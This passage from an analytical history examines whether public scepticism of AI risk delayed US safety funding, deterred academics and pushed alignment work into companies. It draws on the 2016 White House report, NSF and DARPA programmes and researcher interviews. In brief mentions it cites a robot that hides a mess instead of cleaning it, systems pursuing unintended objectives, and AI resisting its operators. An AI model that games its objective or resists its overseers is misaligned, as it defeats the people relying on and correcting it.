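Six weeks later, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's main statement on AI. The council's technology committee, made up of federal officials, wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It cited a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and noted that dystopian scenarios had long been a subject of science fiction. The covering letter called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. That is hard to reconcile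 with a less sceptical forecast that the officials left to the body of the report, a survey of AI researchers in which half gave at least even odds of it by 2040, only 24 years away.

The argument from distance reached the White House, but officials there drew a different conclusion from it than Ng did. They reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and also invest in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

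This was a sensible way to avoid taking sides and is roughly right about which research to start with, but it is less convincing about how much to spend. Two governments might both fund research on reliable machines, but one that expected dangerous AI within a generation would probably spend more than one that thought it a fantasy.

The committee took the technical side of safety seriously and quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the June workshop. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster, or covers up a mess instead of removing it. Such examples let officials discuss a machine with a badly chosen objective without having to believe in superintelligence.

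Both camps were pleased with the result. MIRI called it "very promising". In his reply to Russell and Dafoe, Etzioni wrote that the White House report had eased his worry about how the media misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The companion research plan went further towards MIRI's view. The officials who coordinate federal computing research published it as NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. They made the safety and security of AI one of the plan's strategies, and listed the mismatch between what people want and what they program as one of the main difficulties. A short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" starts from the possibility that AI systems will some day rewrite their own software. It calls for research on:

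- checking that a system still behaves as its designers intended;
- confining systems during testing;
- learning people's values by inference;
- designing values that provably survive self-modification.

Brooks dismissed both self-improving programs and proofs about their values a year later. The planners cited Amodei, Russell and Yampolskiy in this part of the plan. They also cited a paper co-written by Etzioni as a source for the idea of one AI monitoring whether another obeys the law. The plan is evidence against the view that the sceptics had captured federal science policy by October 2016.

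However, the plan provided no money to carry out that passage. It also set no research agenda for individual agencies, which kept their own missions, priorities and budgets. Officers who wanted to fund alignment could now cite a White House document, but no officer had to act on it.

### What the agencies paid for

Before any of this, NSF had invited research on systems that recognise their own limits and predict their own breakdowns. In a public letter to researchers dated 28 August 2015, *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research*, it listed five topics, including how to ensure a system's behaviour after deployment and how to modify that behaviour when something goes wrong.

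Stuart Russell had pressed for some of this language, which resembled the Future of Life Institute's own call for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, NSF programme director Hector Munoz-Avila had contacted Russell partly because of AI researchers' open letter of January 2015. The letter had therefore helped to change the wording of a federal research call within eight months. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over such calls than the staff had expected.

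NSF changed only the wording, explaining that this was "neither a special competition nor a new program". Safety proposals would compete for the same money as everything else in its existing Robust Intelligence programme. Officers could return a proposal without review if it lacked a clear connection to that programme. Applicants still had to persuade reviewers who might prefer work on computer vision or robotics.

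DARPA spent substantial money on its Explainable AI programme, which it planned in 2015 and which began research in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the aim as systems whose decisions users can understand and trust to the right degree. One of several teams had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*), slightly more than the total for all 37 awards in the first round of FLI's competition.

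The programme's purpose was practical, since soldiers and analysts need to know when to trust a machine. Open Philanthropy thought the publicity around FLI's competition might have influenced the programme, but had no specific information about a connection. Assured Autonomy had a similarly practical purpose. DARPA (2017) announced it for machines that keep learning after deployment, such as driverless vehicles and drones. DARPA (2020) explained that without formal assurances of safety, the armed forces could not trust such systems enough to use them widely.

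| Year | Programme | Known amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | NSF letter on self-monitoring systems | No new money | Systems that recognise and correct their own failures |
| 2017 | DARPA Explainable AI | Nearly $8m for one team | Decisions that users can understand |
| 2017 | DARPA Assured Autonomy | | Safe vehicles and drones that learn |
| 2018 | NSF Smart and Autonomous Systems | | Robots, vehicles and power grids that adapt to their own limits |
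| 2023 | NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m over two years | Strong evidence that learning systems are safe |

Before the 2023 programme, only the 2015 letter has a documented link to people who worried about superintelligence, and even there NSF made the case in terms of ordinary robustness. NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems* describes the 2018 programme as funding machines that can detect when they are outside their areas of expertise. This research could still be useful for alignment, since a method that explains why a network misread an image might also reveal that a far more capable system is pursuing the wrong goal. The agencies were paying for safety research that Smith and Koenig could support, and some alignment researchers could have applied for the money by describing their work in the same terms.

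### NSF's first safety programme

On 27 February 2023, NSF opened a competition offering $10 million a year for two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed about $5 million of the $20 million. The agency had prepared for the competition with an earlier round of its AI institutes, for which NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* listed "Trustworthy AI" as one of six themes.

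NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, was much closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than the 2015 letter was. NSF wanted methods to reverse-engineer the internal logic of trained models and find unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Its list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", the problem Russell described. NSF also welcomed work on the large general models that companies adapt for many purposes.

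NSF ruled out projects that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of making them more accurate. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 that FLI's grantees might continue their old research under a new label, and these rules would have made that harder.

The awards were also large enough for a professor to build a research group. NSF expected to make nine awards a year, which works out to about $1.1 million each over three or four years. FLI's first-round awards had averaged about $190,000.

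NSF published the call before the best-known changes of mind among leading experts that year, and an agency needs months to negotiate a partnership and write the rules. Those experts' public reversals therefore cannot explain the programme. Whatever had held NSF back was already weakening while many prominent researchers still dismissed existential risk.

Britain took a similar path. In 2022 its main public research funder offered £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI, with trustworthy AI as one of several priorities. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models. In July 2025 the taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, opened a £15 million fund specifically for alignment research, with money from governments, charities and companies.

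In the United States, private donors still provided most of the funding. Federal agencies have "a limited appetite for alignment research", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The article gives no figures for this, and Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder, but the claim is consistent with the small size of the NSF programme, which even at $10 million a year came to about one percent of what the government had spent on AI research in 2015.

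### Why it took eight years

Slow procedures explain only part of the gap between the open letter and the NSF programme. DARPA took about two years to get from planning Explainable AI to starting the research. If NSF needed two or three years to set up a programme, it could have had one by 2018, about five years earlier than it did.

A shortage of applicants probably mattered more. FLI's competition had shown that many academics would accept money for safety research, but also that very strong proposals were scarcer than expected. NSF also needs researchers in a field to judge one another's work. In 2023 it listed creating "a community of researchers" among the new programme's aims, which suggests its officers did not think an adequate one existed. Dismissal may have contributed to this shortage by keeping students out of the subject in 2016 who would otherwise have been ready to apply in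 2020.

Agencies also prefer work with a foreseeable practical use, and DARPA's record suggests that this preference was strong. Its managers could ignore hostile professors more easily than NSF's officers could, but they still funded work on drones, vehicles and explanations for users, because those were problems the Pentagon had. This is moderate evidence that peer reviewers were not the main obstacle. It isn't stronger because DARPA's managers come from the same profession as the reviewers and may have shared their doubts.

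The technology had changed too. NSF opened its 2023 call by observing that AI systems were growing rapidly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. Applicants in 2016 had no powerful general-purpose system to study, but by 2023 they could name the model they would test in a safety proposal. Reviewers could see why such work was useful even if they had no interest in extinction risk.

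Private money may also have reduced demand for public grants. A researcher already supported by Open Philanthropy had little reason to spend weeks on a proposal for a general NSF competition. This would make the agencies look less interested than they were, because program officers judge a subject partly by how many good proposals they receive on it.

Together, these causes could explain most of the delay even if the op-eds had no effect. The sceptics' influence is easier to see in how officials justified safety research than in any refusal to fund it. The White House called superintelligence remote and put present problems first, and the agencies funded safety research as work on reliability. This emphasis probably reduced funding for more speculative research with no near-term use, such as MIRI's work on self-modifying systems. But it may have helped researchers like Amodei, who could illustrate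 the same worries with the example of a cleaning robot.

Reviewers' comments on individual proposals would be much better evidence than official reports, but NSF keeps both its reviews and rejected proposals confidential. Applicants can publish the reviews they receive, but few publicize a rejection. The reviews would also miss researchers who didn't apply because they expected ridicule.

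## Did stigma keep academics and students out?

Stigma probably kept some people out of AI safety, mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers. It is much less clear that public commentary caused the stigma. The researcher who has described the mockery in most detail says it faded around 2016, while the op-eds were still appearing, and was replaced by a polite lack of interest. Some academics also distrusted the safety community because of its own habits. Yet when funders offered money for safety research, many professors and students applied.

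### How stigma could work in a university

A professor can steer a student away from a subject without criticizing it. Dan Hendrycks, now director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022 that doctoral students in machine learning usually work on what their advisers work on, which is usually what the advisers have grants for. An adviser with a Pentagon grant for object recognition might turn down an alignment project without having any opinion about superintelligence.

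Students also need papers. Hendrycks and Woodside put the median at two lead-author papers at top conferences over a doctorate of five or six years, even at universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. With so few papers, even moderate prejudice among reviewers would matter. A student who made nine submissions, each with a 22.5% chance of acceptance, would average two papers and have about a 10% chance (0.775⁹) of having none accepted. If hostile reviewers halved the chance of acceptance for safety papers, that risk would rise to about 34% (0.8875⁹).

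Researchers can seldom tell whether prejudice led to a safety paper's rejection, because reviewing involves so much luck. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

A hiring committee can turn down a candidate with good papers because it doubts that the field has a future. Colleagues can avoid discussing the work, which leaves a researcher without collaborators or useful criticism even though it does no formal harm.

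All of this can also happen to an unfashionable subject that nobody ridicules. Hendrycks and Woodside stress that machine learning advances through benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods, and that a new subfield first needs a good way to measure progress. Alignment had few such tests in 2016. A student may have chosen image recognition instead because progress there was easier to show, which would help them finish a doctorate, and not because professors found alignment silly.

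### From mockery to polite indifference

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field during the boom that followed deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. In 2026, he recalled that the deep learning researchers around him wrote off Stuart Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning, and dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as philosophy. Russell's textbook had made him the obvious counterexample to the claim that no real expert was worried, but it counted for little with people who thought his kind of AI was out of date. Their objection to him owed more to a rivalry within AI than to press coverage.

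Krueger says the open mockery mostly stopped in about 2016. He credits the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first safety workshop at a top machine learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. After that, most researchers treated it with the same respect as any other topic, though a few went on mocking it. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool, mention their own speciality, such as computer vision, and show no sign of wondering whether he was right. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs they would rather not hear about.

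The date fits poorly with the idea that op-eds created the hostility. Crawford's and Etzioni's articles came out in 2016, Brooks's essay in 2017, and Zador and LeCun's in 2019. If articles like these were the main cause, mockery should have become more common after 2016. Krueger's memory covers only one part of the field, and he wrote it down a decade later. But Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, noticed a similar improvement in later years. In Hobbhahn (2022), *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, he reports that such conversations had become much easier than about three years before, though he says he may just have got better at them or gained some authority by starting a doctorate.

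Other recollections are more negative. Hendrycks and Woodside, relying mainly on Hendrycks's experience, wrote in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words in machine learning, and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. Late in 2025, Krueger himself told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

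These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. People can be polite about a subject without wanting to work on it, and a subject that no longer provokes open ridicule can still look bad on a job application.

Hendrycks and Woodside trace part of the taboo to the AI winters, the periods when funding and interest dried up after researchers had promised too much. The winters made it disreputable to talk about general AI, and therefore hard to talk about its dangers. On that account, Ng and Brooks were partly expressing a taboo that was already decades old. Krueger mentions Ng's remark about Mars as an example of what researchers then believed, not as the reason they believed it.

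### A known risk to a career

The best direct evidence of deterrence comes from Hobbhahn, who spoke to between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, at poster sessions, in talks and in private. Most were more open to the subject than he had expected. But they knew that AI safety was not an established academic field, that other academics often thought it "not serious" or "too abstract", and that they might not be able to publish. They often cared most about whether they could work on safety and still have an academic career.

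Even people who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. Many preferred to describe their existing topic in a way that sounded more like safety. Hobbhahn thought this was understandable, given the risks and rewards doctoral students face.

He found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, but had met only a handful of them. He suggests this was because their status depended on their current field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had learned from years of working with AI that it usually falls short of what was promised. Only the last reason has much to do with whether the danger is real.

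Hobbhahn was also learning how to present the subject. People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with extinction, but they became interested when he began with the difficulty of understanding or controlling a neural network. So a student could probably have worked on interpretability in 2022 with little stigma, while one who announced a thesis on human extinction would have faced more.

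### The Gates interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. The project's page, *Interviews*, explains that Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates approached people by unsolicited email and paid them, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. About two-thirds worked in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

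Gates presented the researchers with the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked what they thought. At some point in the conversation, 57% agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, only 13 were potentially interested. The share among all the researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments.

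Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that they would need to see the problem in existing systems, or that they were too far from the front of the field to help. Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, did not list fear of ridicule among the main reasons they drew from the transcripts. Almost all of the 13 who were interested said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who wanted an incentive could have been thinking partly of the career risk that Hobbhahn's students described. People may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they fear what colleagues will think.

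Many respondents knew too little about the subject to avoid it deliberately. About three-quarters knew of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. This supports Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the apparent scepticism. Stigma could still have had an indirect effect, since students seldom hear about a subject if their professors are embarrassed to teach it.

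Gates wrote to the researchers again five or six months later (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). Of the 86 contacted, 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Gates found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 between sympathy and rank. This is the opposite of what one would expect if professors at the best universities had been the source of the hostility. Researchers with more well-cited papers were also more sympathetic on average. Age made little difference, which counts against Hobbhahn's impression of senior academics. Gates examined dozens of such relationships without correcting for the number of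 tests, so some of them may be due to chance. Academics were no less sympathetic than people in companies, and slightly more willing to work on alignment.

AI safety could have been professionally risky to work on even if many researchers privately sympathized with it. Suppose most members of a department find the argument reasonable, but each thinks the others find it absurd. Nobody raises it, and a student concludes that the whole department is hostile. Public commentary could do harm this way even if few researchers agreed with it, because an op-ed by a famous scientist is one of the few signs a student has of what the profession thinks. Gates asked researchers for their own views. Testing this explanation would also require asking what they thought their colleagues believed.

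### Distrust of the safety community itself

Some academics kept away because of how and where safety researchers wrote. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine learning researchers several introductions to AI safety and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, came first, and Russell came in the middle. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in effective altruism tend to admire, came last. The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted evidence.

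The researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because there was less to disagree with, rather than because of his credentials. One reader pointed out that the posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Another suggested giving people the same texts under different authors' names to separate the effect of the writer's reputation from that of the content. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted the team would have the time and money for that experiment.

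Safety researchers have made similar complaints about themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the community had made. Nine said it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and eight said it was too insular. Two wanted more contact with academia, because so much of the research appeared only on the online forum LessWrong or its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Two others thought jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, made the community sound like a cult.

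Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so McLean heard little of its side. But Evan Hubinger, one of the 17, defended its theoretical work by arguing that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time. That is a fair defence of the research, but it would not have helped a student whose reviewers wanted experiments.

Krueger wrote that LessWrong had endorsed arguments that depended on unstated assumptions, and that machine learning researchers concluded its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety researchers had made themselves "fairly unlikable" by complaining too much for the amount of good work they had produced.

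The safety community also chose some of its distance from academia. According to Transformer, Krueger found that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual places, none of which concerned hostile reviewers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

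Style does not explain all the distrust, since most of the researchers whom Gates interviewed had not heard of alignment and are unlikely to have read much on its forums. The two kinds of stigma also reinforced each other. A professor who had never read LessWrong could learn to distrust its writers from Naam, Brooks or Calo, who stressed that the alarm came from outside AI research. But the community could change how it wrote without having to persuade any columnists, and some of its members did. Hendrycks has explained that he and three colleagues wrote their 2021 paper "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

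### What academics did when they had the chance

The Future of Life Institute's first competition drew nearly 300 applicants in 2015, when mockery was still common by Krueger's account. In 2016 Russell, who like the competition's senior winners had little to lose, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It gave students a place at a leading university where they could work on alignment without having to justify it.

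Doctoral students are a better test, because they had more to lose. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, more than 175 of them applied for the eight places in the 2019 class of the fellowship, which Open Philanthropy had started in 2018. The winners were at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Oxford, and two of them had won best-paper awards at ICML. Three more classes, from 2020 to 2022, added 25 fellows. Stigma evidently did not stop strong students at leading departments from taking money that a foundation openly gave because of the risks of advanced AI.

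But the fellowship was worth about $290,000 per student over five years, and students did not have to work on existential risk to win it. Open Philanthropy wanted them to make AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus and let them decide what that meant. Smitha Milli was trying to make systems more "value-aligned", which is close to what Russell wanted. Several others worked on reliability, fairness or interpretability. Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks up towards trillions of parameters, which is closer to building powerful AI than to making it safe. Many of the 175 could truthfully have told a sceptical supervisor that they had won a grant for good machine learning.

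The fellowship could also make stigma less of a deterrent, because a student with five years of outside funding depends less on an adviser's grants and is freer to work on something the adviser finds odd.

A few people publicly interested in AI safety got faculty posts. Steinhardt, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a doctoral student, joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. Krueger won a tenure-track post at Cambridge and explained his choice in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). He had been prepared to go anywhere, and would have reconsidered academia only if he could not get into roughly the top 50 to 100 universities. He listed advantages of companies, such as more resources and fewer duties besides research, but did not list hostile colleagues as a reason to avoid universities. He thought a professor would have higher status than a company researcher and more freedom to speak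 out about existential risk from AI, partly because many academics regarded employees of big technology companies as sell-outs.

Another researcher said in an online discussion with Krueger that they had often heard one "cannot publish" on certain safety topics, but had rarely found this to be true. The researcher said such work took more effort to explain and justify, but reviewers respected a new idea if the author explained and justified it well. Hobbhahn's experience also suggests some tolerance. He gave talks on AI safety to his laboratory and to a European machine learning network, and presented an introductory poster at two meetings attended by about 350 doctoral students in total.

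These cases show that open concern about AI risk did not rule out an academic career by 2019 or 2021, but not how many equally good candidates failed to get one. Steinhardt and Krueger also had strong records in ordinary machine learning, which could have made hiring committees more forgiving of an unusual interest.

Academics could also contribute to AI safety without joining its community. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post by technicalities on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that researchers in neighbouring fields were contributing at least about as much as the effective altruism movement, though the writer had little confidence in the particular numbers. If that is even roughly right, stigma around the term "AI safety" would have reduced the number of people using it by more than it reduced the useful work. The stigma would have most reduced work on questions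 that researchers in neighbouring fields had no reason to study, such as how a system might resist its operators.

### The people nobody interviewed

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who stayed. Krueger became a professor, McLean interviewed established safety experts, and Gates selected people who were still submitting papers to machine learning conferences. A student who considered working on alignment in 2016 but chose computer vision after a supervisor laughed at the idea would have had no reason to write about it.

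Interviewing only the people who stayed in the field can make stigma look much weaker than it was. Suppose 100 students want to work on safety, and half have hostile advisers. If 80% of the students with hostile advisers give up, and 10% of the others do, 10 remain from the first group and 45 from the second. Someone who interviewed all 55 would find that only 18% had a hostile adviser, compared with half of the original 100.

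People who stayed in the field can also exaggerate the stigma they faced. Stories of early ridicule appeal to a movement that has since won attention, and a researcher may find it easier to blame prejudice for a rejected paper than to admit the paper was weak. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The losses would have grown over time. Krueger guessed that a professor could produce about ten researchers in five years, and someone at a company about three. If stigma kept five people from becoming professors in 2016, the field could have had about fifty fewer researchers by 2021, though the loss would be smaller if some of the five trained people at companies instead. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that almost no technique from 2009 would have been useful in 2022, but that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been many more professors to teach it.

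Following up with rejected applicants could help show whether stigma kept people out. The Future of Life Institute turned down about 260 proposals in 2015, and Open Philanthropy turned down at least 167 students in 2019. All of these applicants were willing to be associated with AI safety at least once. Researchers could find out how many still worked on it five years later and ask the rest why they stopped, though this would miss everyone who was too wary to apply.

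## Was the work pushed into nonprofits and companies?

Pay, speed and the wish to influence the companies building AI seem to explain more of the moves into nonprofits and companies than academic hostility does. Some researchers who found universities unwelcoming may have taken their AI safety work elsewhere, and much of the field did grow up in nonprofits and companies, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. But MIRI, FHI and DeepMind all existed before the dismissive commentary began, and the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did not give hostile academics as a reason for founding them. Universities' earlier indifference probably mattered too, because it left the first safety researchers with almost nowhere to work in computer science.

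### Which came first

Etzioni's essay appeared in December 2014, and Ng made his remark about Mars two months later. Organisations founded before the essay appeared cannot have been reactions to either.

| Organisation | Started | Kind | Where its first leaders came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Nonprofit | Outside universities |
| FHI | 2005 | University institute | Philosophy at Oxford |
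| DeepMind | 2010 | Company, which Google bought in January 2014 | Mostly University College London |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Nonprofit, with a for-profit arm from 2019 | Google and the payments company Stripe |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | University centre | Computer science at Berkeley |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Company | OpenAI |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Nonprofit | OpenAI |

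DeepMind's founders had ties to the safety community from the beginning. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference popular with people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He talked about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his real aim was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and was MIRI's main donor. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

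DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), recalled in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that some researchers had cheered them on while others had been "very skeptical". They were describing the reception of ambitious AI research in general, and thought the climate had already much improved. They also wrote that they had long stood up for safety as a serious topic, but did not say that anybody had mocked them for it. If scorn helped to drive DeepMind out of the universities, it was scorn for people who tried to build general AI, and it had that effect well before 2015.

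That scorn may even have helped them raise money. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in the company in 2010 partly because it was so clearly contrarian. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Neither Hassabis nor Shane Legg has said that he was pushed out of academia. In the abstract of his talk *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) says DeepMind's founders aimed to combine machine learning with neuroscience to create agents with general intelligence. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that if DeepMind had failed, he would have found a way to do the same work "in academia or wherever". Sixteen very successful years may have softened any early resentment, but someone who felt shut out of universities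 would be unlikely to name them as his fallback.

People at DeepMind could also talk openly about the danger, while a candidate for a university post in those years might have kept quiet about it. According to TIME, Legg often told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. His conversations with Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, left her worried about her children's future.

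### What OpenAI's founders said

OpenAI is a better test of displacement because its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, ten months after Ng's remark, and its co-chairman, Elon Musk, was the most famous person worried about AI. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that when human-level AI arrived, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They contrasted their nonprofit with organisations that answer to shareholders. They did not mention academic hostility or present universities as an obstacle.

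Founders who hope to recruit professors and their students will not criticize them in a press release, so this silence is weak evidence. The founders' actions are more informative. They made Yoshua Bengio and other academics advisers, strongly encouraged their researchers to publish, and promised to collaborate freely with other institutions. The two leaders had not come from university posts either. Sutskever had been a research scientist at Google (Fortune, 2015), and Brockman had been Stripe's chief technology officer.

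Little of the announcement was about safety. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and that they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The second phrase comes from *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy posted on the Future of Life Institute's website the same day. The text now on OpenAI's site has only "as possible".

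The people who ran OpenAI's safety work had clearer reasons for being there. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both attended the company's founding dinner, and each led its safety team at some point, according to Campos and Schiff. They belonged to a group that was less pessimistic than MIRI about the difficulty of making AI safe, and that expected AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden leap. If AI improves gradually, experiments on current systems can teach researchers more about future ones, which gives them more reason to work where the best systems are. After 2020, Amodei left to start Anthropic and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, so both moved from a company rather than a university.

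### Headcounts and what they hide

According to AI Impacts, MIRI was still the largest technical safety group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three to four full-time staff, most of whom had joined at the end of the year. OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. It is unclear whether that range applies to each or to both together, so the three laboratories had between 3.5 and 7 in total. Seb Farquhar based these figures on anecdotal information about hiring that the laboratories had not confirmed.

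Two years earlier he had counted no company spending on safety, so the change was rapid. Part of it came from researchers who moved from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. Only FHI was part of a university, and it was far from a typical computer science department. These moves are therefore evidence that companies attracted people from small specialist institutes, not that computer science departments drove people out.

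Moves like these also make spending a poor measure of where the work was done. Farquhar counted every company researcher at $300,000 a year. If a researcher funded by a $60,000-a-year grant from the Future of Life Institute took a company job, measured spending on that person would rise fivefold, but the number of researchers in the field would not change.

When a few researchers move to companies, the field's total spending can rise sharply. Suppose ten researchers cost $60,000 each, and two of them join a company, where they cost $300,000 each. Total spending rises 80%, from $600,000 to $1.08 million. The company now accounts for 56% of the spending but only 20% of the researchers, so a reader who saw only the budgets would wrongly conclude that most of the field had moved into industry.

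Farquhar acknowledged the problem and said that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere. His figure of $300,000 was reasonable. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, according to Hodson, and had about 700 employees, according to The Times Magazine. That is roughly £286,000 each, or about $370,000 at the exchange rate of the time, excluding computing costs.

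The counts are rougher for the years up to 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists organisations by founding year, gives DeepMind 30 FTE, OpenAI 15 and MIRI 10. Those are recent sizes, and DeepMind's team grew by 39% in 2023 and by at least 37% in 2024. Removing that growth gives about 16 people at the end of 2022 (30 ÷ 1.39 ÷ 1.37), and presumably fewer in 2021. Even so, DeepMind's team had probably grown two- to fourfold since 2016, while MIRI had added only a few researchers.

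University groups grew as well. The same list has 15 FTE in Krueger's group, 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 9 in Steinhardt's group and 4 with Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts, for a total of 38, compared with 45 at DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the founding years are too early. Steinhardt's group is dated 2016, but he joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. Including Anthropic would also tilt the balance further towards companies. Still, the number of people grew in both universities and companies, to a total of about 300 technical researchers by 2022.

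### Pay, computing power and speed

AI researchers with no interest in extinction risk were also joining companies in these years. About 400 of DeepMind's 700 employees had doctorates, and the three or four safety researchers it had a year earlier equaled about 1% of that number. Google's AI division had about 2,000 researchers in 2018, according to a forum thread, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*. Ridicule of AI safety cannot have caused this wider move to companies, because so few of the researchers who moved worked on safety.

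Stigma could still have made safety researchers more likely than others to join companies. Suppose that 50 of every 100 new PhDs in computer vision joined companies, and 60 of every 100 in AI safety did. The ordinary attractions of industry would then account for 50 of the 60, and stigma for at most the other ten. To measure the real difference, a study would have to follow safety researchers and comparable colleagues from the same departments, and ask those who left why.

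Safety researchers give mostly practical reasons for working outside universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

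Krueger said many researchers feel they must be in industry to work on the best models, and that without access their work can seem less relevant. This feeling is partly mistaken, because some company employees report having little more access than academics do. DeepMind's safety team also uses access to recruit, telling applicants in *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that frontier models and plentiful computing power make possible research that would be hard to do elsewhere.

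Other researchers mentioned speed. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, had heard academics call AI safety "not serious" when he was a doctoral student, but he complained about delay rather than rejection. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, he said, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world".

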